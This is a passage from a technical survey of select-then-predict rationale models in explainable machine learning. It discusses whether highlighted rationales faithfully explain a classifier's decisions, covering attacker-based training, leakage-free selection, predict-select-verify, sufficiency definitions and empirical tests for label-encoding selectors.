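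### Searching for words that fool the predictor

A more recent repair, by Liu, Niu and colleagues, targets the false meaning that a code gives to harmless text. It adds an attacker, a second selector that searches a review for text that makes the predictor give the wrong label. In the earlier example, the predictor had learned that a full stop was a sign of a positive review. The attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and get the label "positive". The predictor then trains on that full stop with a target of 50 per cent for each label, so it learns that full stops mean nothing.

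With two labels, the two additions to normal training are:

- The attacker minimises the cross-entropy between the wrong label and the predictor's output on the attack text.
- The predictor minimises the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and its own output on the attack text.

The program alternates between training the attacker and training the other two networks. The mathematical argument covers text that is unrelated to the label in the original data, and assumes an attacker powerful enough to find it.

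The method should also help with words that have some real meaning. Of the 100 invented reviews containing "disappointed", 38 are positive. Suppose the attacker passes on the word from all 38, and the predictor learns to treat them as if 19 were negative and 19 positive. The selector passes it on from another 20 reviews, 18 of which are negative. The combined training signal is equivalent to 37 negative cases out of 58, or 64 per cent. That is far below the inflated 90 per cent and close to the word's true reliability of 62 per cent. The match is partly luck, because the attacker's cases always have a target of 50 per cent, regardless of the word's reliability. In a mixed review, the attacker could also pick genuine evidence for the losing side, and the predictor would then learn to undervalue it.

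To motivate their work, Liu, Niu and colleagues trained a predictor on a random tenth of each beer review, and it labelled about 95 per cent of the training reviews correctly. A classifier trained on full reviews labelled only about 58 per cent correctly from the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. The first predictor had learned to rely on irrelevant text. However, it did poorly on reviews outside the training set, so it may have memorised the fragments. That would be a different fault from sharing a code with a selector, because a code would also work on new reviews.

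The attacker has modestly improved overlap with human markings, the usual test. In the comparison by Liu, Deng and colleagues, who also helped to develop the attacker, it raised the standard method's F1 score by 0.3 to 4.6 points on six sets of reviews. This score measures whether the rationales look right, so it is weak evidence for or against the presence of codes. The attacker makes it harder for the predictor to learn a code, but the selector can still predict a label from the whole review and then select "terrible" to match it.

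Some new training methods do not address the critics' objection. Dai and Goebel train a small select-then-predict model to imitate the rationales of a larger one. In their example, a negative remark about a television adaptation had led the small model to the wrong label, and this training corrected it. Imitation can make the small model more accurate, but if the larger model's selector picks a label before it selects the rationale, the small model's selector will learn to do the same.

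### Choosing only from what is already visible

All these repairs let the selector read the full text before it chooses. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that this is the root of the problem. They say a selector leaks information if its choice reveals anything about the label or the unselected features beyond what the selected features already reveal.

In one example, two numbers are each 0 or 1 at random, and the label is their sum. Getting the sum right every time should require seeing both numbers, but a leaking selector makes it possible with at most one.

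| First number | Second number | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First number is 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second number is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second number is 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

In the first row, the user sees a single 1 as the explanation for the answer 2.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has no leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it selects. Write s(v | x) for the probability that the selector picks the positions v from the input x. For any two inputs x and x′ that agree at those positions, the condition is

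s(v | x) = s(v | x′)

This extends the original guarantee to the whole model. In the first section's table, changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" led the selector to choose a different word, although "Iran" was outside the rationale. Under the new condition, a selector that does not choose at random must pick the same positions after any change outside them, so the predictor receives the same text and gives the same label. The condition is also stricter than Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding, because it rules out the selector whose choice depended on a hidden dial, even though that choice did not give away the label.

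Their practical method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), meets the condition by choosing features in steps. The selector starts with every feature hidden. At each step, it uses only the features it has already revealed to decide whether to stop or reveal more. It can never hide a feature it has revealed. When it stops, the predictor receives all the revealed features. For a patient with chest pain, the selector could reveal the troponin level first and then, depending on the result, the heart scan or the chest X-ray. The doctor would see the blood test, the image and the order in which the selector revealed them.

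SUWR prevents the selector from encoding the label in its choice of text. It also rules out a dominant selector, because the selector cannot base a decision on anything it does not show. The predictor may still use the visible text in a way few readers would guess, such as counting capital letters.

For free text, SUWR's rationales are likely to include many irrelevant words. In a hospital record, the troponin level is always in the same field, so a selector can learn to reveal that field first. In a film review, the verdict could be anywhere, and the selector has to choose the first position with the same probabilities for every review. To find "disappointed" in ninth place, it might have to reveal the first eight words, which would all stay in the rationale. Oosterhuis and colleagues report accurate predictions from few features in their experiments. They also conjecture that, when every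 combination of feature values is possible, SUWR includes every selector that doesn't leak. If so, no other leak-free selection method could avoid these extra words on such data.

### Deciding before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg give up on selecting first. They argue that a developer cannot control what a selector works out before it makes its choice, so a model that claims to select and then predict may really predict, select and predict again. Their alternative, predict-select-verify, makes the early decision official:

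1. The predictor reads the full text x and gives a label, ŷ = m_p(x).
2. The selector looks for a highlight h, a mask whose words support that label.
3. The program checks that the highlighted words alone lead the same predictor to the same label, m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

At least one highlight always passes the check, because highlighting the whole text does. The aim is to find a shorter one that also passes and is informative to the user.

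The best argument for predicting before selecting is that the selector cannot influence a decision that has already been made. The model also loses no accuracy, because it predicts the label from the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can highlight their reasons without making worse decisions, whereas select-then-predict models usually become less accurate.

Predict-select-verify guarantees that the predictor gives the same label when it sees only the highlighted text. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the highlight may not contain all the evidence the predictor considered. The highlight serves as evidence for the decision, not as a summary on which the model based it.

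In return, the user loses the original guarantee about excluded words. If a job applicant's highlighted text omits the word "she", an auditor can no longer infer that the predictor did not read it, because the predictor read the whole application. The rationale also no longer causes the decision, so changing the highlighted words may or may not change the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg say that their method makes both Trojan explanations and dominant selectors impossible. This is true of the dominant selector as they define it, since the selector no longer affects the label. But the user's original problem can return in the predictor. Suppose the predictor labels the film review negative because of "Iran", but the word "disappointed" alone would also be enough to produce a negative label. Then "disappointed" would pass the check, and the user would again see it even though the model's reason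 was "Iran".

The claim about Trojan explanations is also too strong. If the predictor outputs "positive" when it receives only a full stop, a full stop will pass the check for any positive review. Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that the check alone is not enough, and that the selector must find evidence a person would consider meaningful. They give the word "nice" as an example of a valid but not very useful highlight.

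### Why this label and not another

To make highlights more informative, Jacovi and Goldberg borrow an idea from research on how people explain things. A question such as "Why did she drink water?" usually leaves an alternative unstated. "Because she was thirsty" is a good answer if the alternative was not drinking, but not if it was drinking tea. They therefore ask why the model chose one label, called the fact, instead of another, called the foil.

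The user first picks a foil and highlights the words that seem to support it. If the predictor gives some other label to those words, the user has learned that it does not regard them as evidence for the foil. If it does give the foil, the program looks for the smallest addition that changes the label back:

h_c = the shortest highlight that contains h and at least one more word, with m_p(h_c ⊙ x) = m_p(x)

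The added words explain why the model didn't choose the foil. A program can also take the user's place by starting from the longest highlight that produces the foil.

One of their examples is a news story headed "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit". The body of the story reports that a software fault in the company's new phones might reduce its earnings. The correct category is business, but the predictor chose science and technology. The program took business as the foil and produced these results:

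| What the predictor receives | Label |
|---|---|
| Headline and body | Science and technology |
| Body only | Business |
| Body and "Siemens" from the headline | Science and technology |
| Body and "Cell" from the headline | Science and technology |
| Body and "Users" from the headline | Science and technology |

For the business story that the model misread, the contrastive highlight shows that the predictor gets the category right from the body, and that any one of three pieces of the headline is enough to change its answer. A developer can see from this where to look, which the error alone would not show. The finding is also more specific than a list of important words, and it comes from running the actual predictor.

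It still needs interpretation. The body also begins with "Siemens", so the presence of the company's name cannot explain the change in label. The predictor may be reacting to the repetition, to the word's position, or to an unusual headline with all but one of its words missing.

The search can also take a lot of computation, because Jacovi and Goldberg find the shortest addition by trying every possibility. If the user highlights five words of a 40-word story, there are 35 possible additions of one word but 52,360 of four.

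### Predictions from incomplete text

Zheng and colleagues object that this procedure runs the predictor on sentences with words blanked out, which are out-of-distribution inputs, so its labels may be arbitrary. If the predictor labels a fragment "business" only because the input is unlike anything it was trained on, the fragment is not evidence of anything. Searching through thousands of fragments makes this worse, because the search is likely to find the ones that the predictor labels oddly. Zheng and colleagues therefore prefer rationales that are chosen before the prediction, provided that people can understand how the selector chooses them.

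Jacovi and Goldberg had taken some precautions. Their predictor was BERT, a language network that learns to fill in missing words during its initial training, so it had already been trained on text with blanks. They also included randomly highlighted texts when training it to classify. This makes arbitrary answers less likely, but a random highlight may still differ a good deal from one found by a search.

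A newer method trains the network on the very fragments it will offer as explanations. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, call it sufficient subset training. One network reads the full input and produces two outputs, a label and a score between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. The network then reads the input a second time with all the other features replaced, and training minimises

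L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

The first term of the training loss is the usual error on the full input. The second is high if the label from the second reading differs from the label from the first. The third is the sum of the feature scores, which keeps the explanation short. This is close to predict-select-verify, except that the check is part of training and is not enforced for every input. Bassan and colleagues have good reason to train the network to find short explanations, because they prove that finding the shortest one by search is computationally intractable in general.

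The tests of the method used IMDB film reviews and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. The unselected words were replaced with either a standard blank or random words.

| Task | Replacement | Text kept | Label unchanged | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Blanks | 29.0% | 98.1% | 0.89 |
| IMDB | Random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | 0.87 |
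| SNLI | Blanks | 39.0% | 95.9% | 0.32 |
| SNLI | Random words | 53.7% | 95.4% | 0.61 |

The network produced each explanation in about a thousandth of a second. One existing search method did almost as well on IMDB with blanks, keeping 22.6 per cent of the text and preserving 97.9 per cent of the labels, but it took about 15 seconds per review. On SNLI the same search preserved only about half the labels. However, the network's explanations are long, and a user who sees half of a film review highlighted has not learned much about why the model gave its label.

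This training largely answers the objection about unfamiliar inputs, but it makes codes possible again. The same network chooses the features and then labels the fragment, and training rewards it for giving the same label from as few features as possible. It could learn a code, such as the one based on odd and even positions, and use it to label the fragment on the second pass. The code would not affect the decision, which would still come from the full text, but the check would succeed on words that had nothing to do with that decision. REAL-X has the opposite problem, because its predictor cannot learn the selector's code but its training included hardly any inputs as short as a rationale.

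One of Bassan and colleagues' results on handwritten digits looks suspicious for this reason. When they replaced the unselected pixels with random values, the network kept an average of 0.65 per cent of each picture, or about five pixels, and still gave the same label 99.1 per cent of the time. Five pixels seem far too few to identify a digit by what they show, so the network may have learned to recognise which pixels it had kept.

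## Which decision the rationale is supposed to explain

People can ask two questions about the label that a select-then-predict model gives a text. They can ask why the predictor output that label when it received the rationale, or why the whole model output it when it received the text. With r for the rationale, m_s(x) ⊙ x, the questions concern

m_p(r) and m(x)

m(x) and m_p(r) are always the same label, because the whole model returns whatever the predictor returns. This makes it easy to mistake an explanation of one for an explanation of the other. For the review of the film about Iran, both labels are "negative". An explanation of m_p(r) can start from the word "disappointed", but an explanation of m(x) has to start from all thirteen words and account for the twelve that the predictor never received.

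Jain and colleagues openly answer the question about the predictor, while Zheng and colleagues ask about the whole model. Zheng and colleagues point out that everyone already allows the predictor to be a black box, so if the selector is one too, "exactly what about the model is interpretable?" A defender could reply that what the selector passes to the predictor is interpretable. The "certification of exclusion" that Yu and colleagues value is an exact statement about this, and it holds however opaque both networks are. Each side can accept the other's claims, but they disagree about which question a person has in mind when they see a highlighted word beside a label.

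### Causes and intentions

Jacovi and Goldberg use two terms from psychology to approach this disagreement. Causal attribution means identifying the chain of events that led to a behaviour. Social attribution means assigning an intention to the behaviour, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". *Explainable AI* (2017) describes this division as common in attribution theory, the study of how people assign causes to events.

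People readily attribute intentions to things that have none. In a 1944 experiment that Jacovi and Goldberg cite, participants saw emotions and intentions in animated shapes. A program that always translates "doctor" with a masculine form may similarly seem to believe that all doctors are men, even though it has no system of beliefs.

In the film review, the causal explanation is that the selector blanked out twelve words and the predictor output "negative" from the one that remained. A reader who sees "disappointed" highlighted will probably also assume that the highlighting had a purpose. They may think the model picked out the most important word and then judged the review by it, or that it reached a verdict and then pointed to a word that justified it. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, mention other reasons people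 highlight text, such as to mark definitions, unclear passages to look up later, and text that contradicts their own beliefs.

Jacovi and Goldberg call an interpretation method faithful if it accurately describes causal information about how the model reached its decision. It has aligned faithfulness if the model also behaves as people infer from the explanation. Their example of misalignment is a type of network that assembles named building blocks into a graph and runs the graph on the data. The graph describes the computation precisely, but if a block named "count" does something other than counting, someone reading the graph will misunderstand the model.

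In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) sharpen this distinction by dividing an explanation into evidence and its interpretation. Evidence is objective information from the model, and an interpretation is a hypothesis about the role this information plays in the model. They argue that only the interpretation can be aligned or misaligned, because evidence has no meaning of its own. On this view, a rationale is evidence, and nobody can judge whether it is a faithful explanation until someone states what it is supposed to mean.

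### Eight claims about highlighted text

Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that a reader might attach to a highlight, and group six of them into two kinds of behaviour. In the first, the highlight is a summary that contains the important parts of the text, chosen before anyone has an answer in mind. In the second, it is evidence for a decision that the model has already made, possibly on the basis of other text as well. The last two claims describe failures, and few readers would assume them. The table restates the claims and shows whether the design guarantees each one for the predictor's output.

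| Claim about the highlighted text | Behaviour | Guaranteed for the predictor's output? |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the decision | Evidence | No |
| The model chose it after deciding | Evidence | No, the selector runs first |
| It is enough to make the decision | Both | Yes |
| The model chose it without regard to the decision | Summary | No |
| The model chose it before deciding | Summary | Yes |
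| It contains all the information behind the decision | Summary | Yes |
| The pattern of highlighting is enough for the predictor to decide | Failure | No |
| It explains nothing | Failure | No |

The design thus guarantees three of the four summary claims for the predictor. This may be why the rationale seems such a natural explanation, and why its defenders value the guarantee.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the design guarantees none of the six ordinary claims for the whole model's label. The selector may already have computed the label, so the selection may not have come before the decision or been independent of it. A user can't assume that the decision came first either, because the design doesn't require it. The highlighted text may lack some of the information used to produce the label, as when the selector highlights "disappointed" but used "Iran". The text may not even support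 the label, because a selector can signal "positive" by highlighting a full stop.

These failures can occur in any model whose selector has learned the task, though a given model may not have them. The remaining claim, that the text is enough to make the decision, is harder to assess because "enough" has several meanings.

### What "sufficient" means

The model's label, m(x), is by definition the label the predictor returns when given the rationale, m_p(r). In this sense every rationale is sufficient, even a single comma.

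Bassan and colleagues define sufficiency for a single model f, which reads the whole input. They distinguish three kinds, according to what happens to the other features while the selected ones stay fixed:

- A baseline sufficient reason preserves the label when a standard value, such as a blank, replaces every other feature.
- A probabilistic sufficient reason preserves it with a probability of at least 1 − δ when the other features vary at random, where δ is a small number that the user chooses.
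- A robust sufficient reason preserves it under every change to the other features within some permitted range.

To apply these definitions to a whole select-then-predict model, we set f to m, so the selector must choose again after each change. The guarantee then doesn't ensure that the rationale meets any of the three. The baseline version is close to Camburu's proposed check, which runs the selected words through the entire model as if they were a complete review. The robust version fails for "disappointed" if changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" turns the label positive. Bassan and colleagues consider this strict version particularly useful for safety-critical systems, where a single exception may matter.

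Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, distinguish two properties that show the limits of the guarantee. An explanation system is consistent if inputs with the same explanation always get the same label. It is sufficient if every input that an explanation applies to gets the same label as the input it was given for, even if the system explains the two differently. Suppose a program labels a photograph "savannah" and gives the explanation "contains a zebra". Sufficiency requires it to label every photograph with a zebra "savannah", including one for which its explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

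A select-then-predict model with a fixed predictor is perfectly consistent, because the same rationale (including word positions, if the predictor receives them) always produces the same output. But the rationale may be far from sufficient. In the invented example with 100 reviews containing "disappointed", the selector passed that word to the predictor only for the 20 reviews that also mentioned Iran. For the other 80, it passed other words. Suppose the model labels all 20 of the first group negative and 44 of the other 80.

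| Property | Reviews that count | Labelled negative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 20 with "disappointed" as the rationale | 20 | 100% |
| Sufficiency | 100 containing "disappointed" | 64 | 64% |

If a user saw "disappointed" beside a negative label and expected the same label for other reviews with that word, they would be wrong about one in three of those reviews.

Perfect consistency is also less reassuring than it sounds, because explanations that only encode the label can achieve it. Dasgupta and colleagues show that consistency equals the accuracy with which someone could recover the labels from the explanations alone, knowing how often each label occurs among inputs with the same explanation. A model that shows a violet node for "positive" and a green one for "negative" is perfectly consistent because the predictor can recover the label from the color.

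Both scores depend on the data. On a website where every review containing "disappointed" also mentioned Iran, the sufficiency in this example would rise to 100 per cent without any change to the model. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that people may need to assess faithfulness again in each new setting. The guarantee about the predictor does not need to be reassessed, but it does not cover faithfulness in this sense.

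### Disputing, debugging and taking advice

Whether the gap matters depends partly on how the rationale is used. People draw different conclusions from highlights in each of the three uses Jacovi and Goldberg describe: disputing a decision, debugging an error and taking advice.

Suppose a company's model rejects a job application and highlights "two years' experience". The applicant objects that the model ignored her diploma. The predictor did not read about the diploma, but the selector read the whole application, so she cannot conclude that the model ignored it. She has a stronger argument if she objects that two years' experience is no reason to reject anyone. Consistency ensures that the model rejects every application with this exact rationale, so she can challenge that as a policy. But she cannot conclude that five years' experience would have got her the job, since the selector might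 then have chosen different text.

Suppose a developer is debugging the model that chooses between a heart scan and a chest X-ray based on the patient's troponin level. The model shows the X-ray and predicts survival, but the patient dies. The developer can conclude that the predictor used only the X-ray, and could then give it the heart scan instead. If the prediction changes to death, the selector seems to have picked the wrong image.

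However, during training the predictor received heart scans only from patients with abnormal troponin, who were at higher risk. It may have learned to treat any heart scan as a sign of higher risk, whatever the scan shows. Because of the guarantee, the developer knows what the predictor received and can run the experiment, but the result does not clearly show whether the error lay in the selection or in the prediction.

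One task in Jain and colleagues' study was to determine from the abstract of a medical trial how a treatment affected some outcome. The abstracts averaged 349 words or punctuation marks, and the models kept 10 per cent, or about 35. Suppose a doctor wants advice on whether a drug reduced pain, and the model answers "yes" and highlights "pain scores fell significantly in the treatment group". The doctor can read this passage and judge that it supports the answer. She doesn't need the guarantee of faithfulness to do this, because the passage would support the answer equally well if a colleague had found it.

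She cannot conclude that the rest of the abstract agrees. The next sentence might say that the difference disappeared after six months, and the selector may have left it out because it supported the opposite conclusion. The guarantee ensures that the predictor did not use that sentence, so she has a reason to read the full abstract.

### Where an explanation may stop

Defenders can reply that every explanation leaves something out. If a second rationale explained the selector's choice, a second selector would have to choose that rationale, and its choice would need explaining too. Jacovi and colleagues are sympathetic to part of this reply, and note that people accept explanations from each other without any guarantee that they are correct.

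They count an explanation as successful if it gives the reader a mental model of the system and a reasonable search finds no further observations that contradict it. This standard is more lenient than demanding a full account of the network, but the rationale "disappointed" would still fail if someone changed "Iran" and the label turned positive. When an explanation leaves a gap, readers tend to fill it with their own assumptions, which may be wrong.

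One of their examples shows how an explanation, and likewise a rationale, can stop too early. A self-driving car hits a wall. It was travelling at 50 km/h in a 20 km/h zone because debris on its camera made the software misread the sign. "The car was going too fast" is a true explanation and might satisfy a passer-by, but an engineer who wants to prevent the next crash needs to know about the debris.

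The critics also don't have to demand an endless series of explanations. If no change outside the rationale ever altered the label, a user could predict the model's behaviour from the rationale without knowing anything about the selector. An explanation of the whole model's label can therefore stop at the relation between the text and the label. Zheng and colleagues ask for more, since they require people to understand how the selector chooses, and the reply about endless explanations is stronger against that demand.

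Rizzo and colleagues offer a way to give partial credit. They describe a model as a chain of steps and call the share of the chain that some evidence bears on its explanatory potential. They suggest scoring an explanation as

Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ

where εᵢ is the evidence's explanatory potential at step i, and φᵢ is how accurately the interpretation describes that step. Suppose the selector and the predictor each have twelve layers of equal weight, and the weights add up to 1. The rationale affects only the predictor's twelve, so even a perfect interpretation of those layers would score no more than 0.5.

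This reflects the idea that explaining half of a model is worth something, but counting layers doesn't show where the decision takes place. In Zheng and colleagues' disguised model, the predictor's layers only reproduce a label that the selector has already determined, yet an explanation of those layers would still get half credit.

### When the selector doesn't matter

Liu, Deng and colleagues avoid the problem with a data-centric reading, in which the rationale is evidence for the true label Y rather than for the model's prediction Ŷ. It then doesn't matter how the selector found a passage, because people can judge for themselves whether it supports the label. This is a good answer to the critics for someone who wants to find the relevant part of a long document.

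A rationale that supports the correct decision helps much less with disputes and debugging, which usually begin when someone believes that Ŷ is wrong. The rejected applicant wants to know why the model turned her down, and a passage that supports the correct decision does not explain that. Such a rationale helps the doctor more, but only when the model's answer is right. When the answer is wrong, the highlighted passage may make it look plausible. Developers who aim for this kind of rationale can therefore no longer claim to explain the model's decisions, including its mistakes.

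### A selector that people can follow

Another reply is that developers could use a simple, transparent rule as the selector. A rule that selects the first 50 words would make the rationale robustly sufficient for the whole model, because later words could not affect the selection or the prediction. A rule that selects every word on a published list of opinion words would be nearly as clear. Adding another listed word to the text might change the label, but that word would appear in the rationale.

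FRESH comes close to this in form, because its rule for extracting words is simple. But the rule depends on scores from a network that has learned the task, and how that network scores the words is still unexplained. FRESH could use any other scoring method, including one that had never learned the task.

Such a selector would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, perhaps by very different amounts on different tasks. Jain and colleagues' test with human readers gives a rough idea of the loss, because words chosen at random cannot encode a decision made by the selector. On film reviews, people found random runs of words nearly as useful as the runs that FRESH selected, but scattered random words much less useful. The random runs worked well partly because they were long, at about 220 words or punctuation marks (30 per cent of the average review's 728). A shorter random passage would presumably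 leave out the reviewer's verdict more often.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest a selector that summarises the text without access to the task. Such a selector could not learn to steer the predictor, and its choices could not depend on a decision it had never learned to make. But the summary might still not be sufficient. A summariser might include a complaint about a film's length more often when the film is about politics. If reviews of political films were also more negative, the predictor could learn to treat that complaint as a stronger sign of a negative review than it is. A selector without access to the task can therefore still convey hidden information about the label. A fixed rule avoids this only if people can see which words affect its choice.

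People are unlikely to acquire this understanding just by watching a trained selector. Zheng and colleagues showed ten of a model's selections to graduate students who knew machine learning, then asked them to match rationales to the original and slightly edited versions of 20 sentences. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, when guessing would have given about 40. The study was small, but it gives no evidence that the students had learned how the selector worked.

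### Facts and definitions

Part of the disagreement is empirical. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The observer sees an answer with and without its explanation, then predicts the output for a slightly different question. The same test would suit select-then-predict models. If observers who saw the rationale predicted the whole model's labels better than those who did not, the rationale would be a useful explanation of the whole model, even if the selector were opaque.

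The result would depend heavily on which related inputs were tested. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a test of how well people can predict a model will not necessarily detect a dominant selector. Observers who saw "disappointed" might predict the model very well on a set of edits that never changed "Iran". The test would therefore need to include edits outside the rationale, with the selector choosing again after each one. If one such edit in a hundred changed the label, the critics' distinction would make little practical difference for that model, but if thirty did, it would be misleading to present the rationale as the reason for the label.

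How readers interpret a highlight is also an empirical question. Jacovi and Goldberg based their eight claims on reasoning about how people explain behaviour, and did not survey users. If most users took a rationale to mean only "the second part of the program read these words", the guarantee would cover everything they believed about it. That seems unlikely for people who have never heard of a selector, but developers could bring users closer to this interpretation by labelling the highlight accurately.

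Whether "the model's decision" means m_p(r) or m(x) is a matter of definition that no experiment can settle, and so is how complete an account must be to count as an "explanation". Either meaning of "decision" is acceptable if the developer states it. But it is misleading to show that a rationale is faithful to m_p(r) and then give it to a job applicant or a doctor as the reason for m(x).

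## Whether trained models really hide their reasons

The counterexamples and proofs show that a selector can hide the reasons for a label and that training sometimes rewards this, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model. Researchers have looked for hidden reasons in trained classifiers of reviews, digits, X-rays, molecules and factual claims, and found some clear cases, but also models that seem to select sensible evidence.

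### Reading the decision from the mask

If the mask encodes the label, someone who sees the mask but none of the words should be able to recover the label. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this by training a separate network to predict each model's decision from its mask alone, a row of zeros and ones. The figures are the percentages of decisions this network predicted correctly.

| Task | Chance | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
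|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| Topic of news articles | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Findings of medical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |
| Reviews of electronics | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |

The largest margin over chance was 19 points, for the jointly trained model of Lei and colleagues on IMDB reviews. But beating chance is only weak evidence that a model hides its reasons, because a mask can predict the decision for several reasons even when the model hides nothing.

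One is class balance, since the chance figures hold only if a model gives each label equally often. If a model labelled 59 per cent of sentences positive, a network that always guessed "positive" would be right 59 per cent of the time without looking at the mask.

Another is length, since a mask has one digit for every word of the text. In a second test, Jacovi and Goldberg gave a network only the length of a text and its counts of capital letters and marks such as commas, full stops and brackets. From the full news articles, these counts predicted 41.4 per cent of the decisions, as many as the masks did, so the news masks may contain no code. On IMDB, the same counts from the full reviews predicted only 51.2 per cent, so length explains little of the 69.1 per cent.

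The usual position of opinion words could explain more of the result. Suppose a selector always picks the sentence that contains the reviewer's verdict, without using position to signal the label. If that sentence is in the second half of 75 out of 100 positive reviews but only 37 out of 100 negative ones, a network could predict "positive" whenever the mask selects the second half and "negative" otherwise. It would be right on 75 of the positive reviews and 63 of the negative ones, or 69 per cent overall. These numbers are invented, but running the same test on passages marked by people would give real ones. If the human markings predicted the label as well as the selector's masks do, the position of the evidence would account for the result.

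The signal is also weak compared with a full code, which would supply one bit per decision if the decisions were evenly divided between two labels. With that split, predicting 69.1 per cent of the decisions requires at least 0.11 bits per decision from the mask, and the figure for FRESH is about 0.005 bits. These are lower limits, since a better network might extract more. However, the jointly trained model also made 22 per cent more errors on IMDB than a full-text classifier of the same kind. A selector that had learned to classify the reviews and pass on its labels through a reliable code could have avoided most of those extra errors.

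The second test also looked for codes in the selected text. If a selector uses commas and full stops as a code, those marks should predict the decision better in the rationale than in the full text.

| Counts taken from | News articles | IMDB | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 41.4 | 51.2 | 56.4 |
| Rationales of Lei and colleagues | 46.8 | 57.8 | 60.4 |
| Rationales of FRESH | 43.3 | 52.5 | 57.7 |

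Selection made the counts more predictive in every case, by 4 to 7 points for the jointly trained model and by 1 to 2 points for FRESH. This comparison is fairer than the one with chance because it accounts for what the full text's punctuation already reveals. But a good rationale for a business story may contain many company names, and therefore many capital letters, even if the selector isn't using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that nothing guarantees that the predictor ignores such signals.

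### Giving the rationale to another judge

Liu, Niu and colleagues built their attacker as a repair, but it can also test what the predictor uses. On three sets of beer reviews, it succeeded very often against a model with standard joint training, but only about 50 per cent of the time against a model with the repair. They infer that the standard predictor had learned meaningless patterns, though some attacks may have succeeded by picking real praise out of a negative review.

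EVAL-X is a more informative test, in which a separately trained evaluator predicts the label from the rationale. Jethani and colleagues used it to compare their own method, REAL-X, with three jointly trained models: L2X, INVASE and BASE-X. They built BASE-X as a control that uses the same optimisation procedure and length penalty as REAL-X but is trained jointly. The results for handwritten digits were as follows.

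| Model | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A classifier that saw the whole picture scored 97.8 per cent. L2X came within two percentage points of that score while selecting only one pixel, but the evaluator did little better than chance when given that pixel. This is the clearest case of label encoding in an ordinarily trained model. BASE-X sometimes signalled that a digit was a 1 or a 7 by selecting a few pixels or none.

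However, the test conditions made a code more likely. Jethani and colleagues tried several settings for each method and kept the one that selected the fewest pixels while staying within 5 per cent of the full classifier's accuracy. For L2X, the choices ranged from one pixel to 200. A developer who wanted readable explanations would be unlikely to choose one pixel, and the result does not show how L2X behaves with 200.

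The evaluator's score can also fall when the selection contains no code. Its training images usually showed about half of the 784 pixels, so a nearly empty picture is unlike anything it was trained on. According to the paper, INVASE selected much the same pixel positions for every digit. A fixed set of positions cannot encode anything, yet the evaluator scored 43 points lower than INVASE's own predictor. Small variations in the set may have carried some information, but much of the gap could reflect the evaluator's difficulty with such sparse pictures.

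REAL-X also has a gap, of about 7 points, although its predictor trains on random masks just as the evaluator does. Its selector may have learned to exploit mistakes that its own predictor makes but another network would not. A gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence of a code, but the 85-point gap for L2X is far too large to explain this way. BASE-X has a gap of 36 points. It differs from REAL-X mainly in its joint training, which probably accounts for most of the difference between their gaps.

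Jethani and colleagues repeated the test on chest X-rays, half of them from patients with an enlarged heart. The selector chose patches of 16 by 16 pixels. With ten patches per image, L2X correctly diagnosed 75.0 per cent of 300 test images, close to the 78.0 per cent of a classifier that saw the whole image. The evaluator, given the same patches, was right only 54.0 per cent of the time. For BASE-X, the corresponding figures were 74.3 and 51.7 per cent. With 300 images, sampling error would account for only a few points of these differences.

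A doctor recognises an enlarged heart by comparing its width with that of the chest, so useful patches should include the heart's edges. Two radiologists looked at the selections for 50 of the X-rays, in random order, and ranked the four methods by whether the patches contained enough information for a diagnosis. The average ranks (1 is best) were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

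These rankings measure plausibility, so alone they would be little evidence of how the models worked, but here they support the other result. If the model's own predictor can get the diagnosis from the patches when neither a radiologist nor a separately trained network can, the predictor is probably relying on which patches were chosen. REAL-X's good ranking is weaker evidence in its favour, because a selector that has already made the diagnosis can also choose sensible patches. A high EVAL-X score doesn't prove that there is no code either, since *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two handmade codes for film reviews that the test missed.

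### Leaving out a feature that always matters

With real data, nobody knows for certain which features a good explanation should include, so Jethani and colleagues also used artificial data with eleven random numbers per example. In their first dataset, the label depends on features 1 and 2 if feature 11 is below zero, and on features 3 to 6 otherwise. The other two datasets have the same structure but use different features or formulas. Feature 11, the control-flow feature, matters for every example. The table gives the percentage of examples in which each method selected it.

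| Dataset | REAL-X | BASE-X | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 35.0 | 41.1 | 24.3 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 24.5 | 47.2 | 31.2 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 27.2 | 37.6 | 61.5 |

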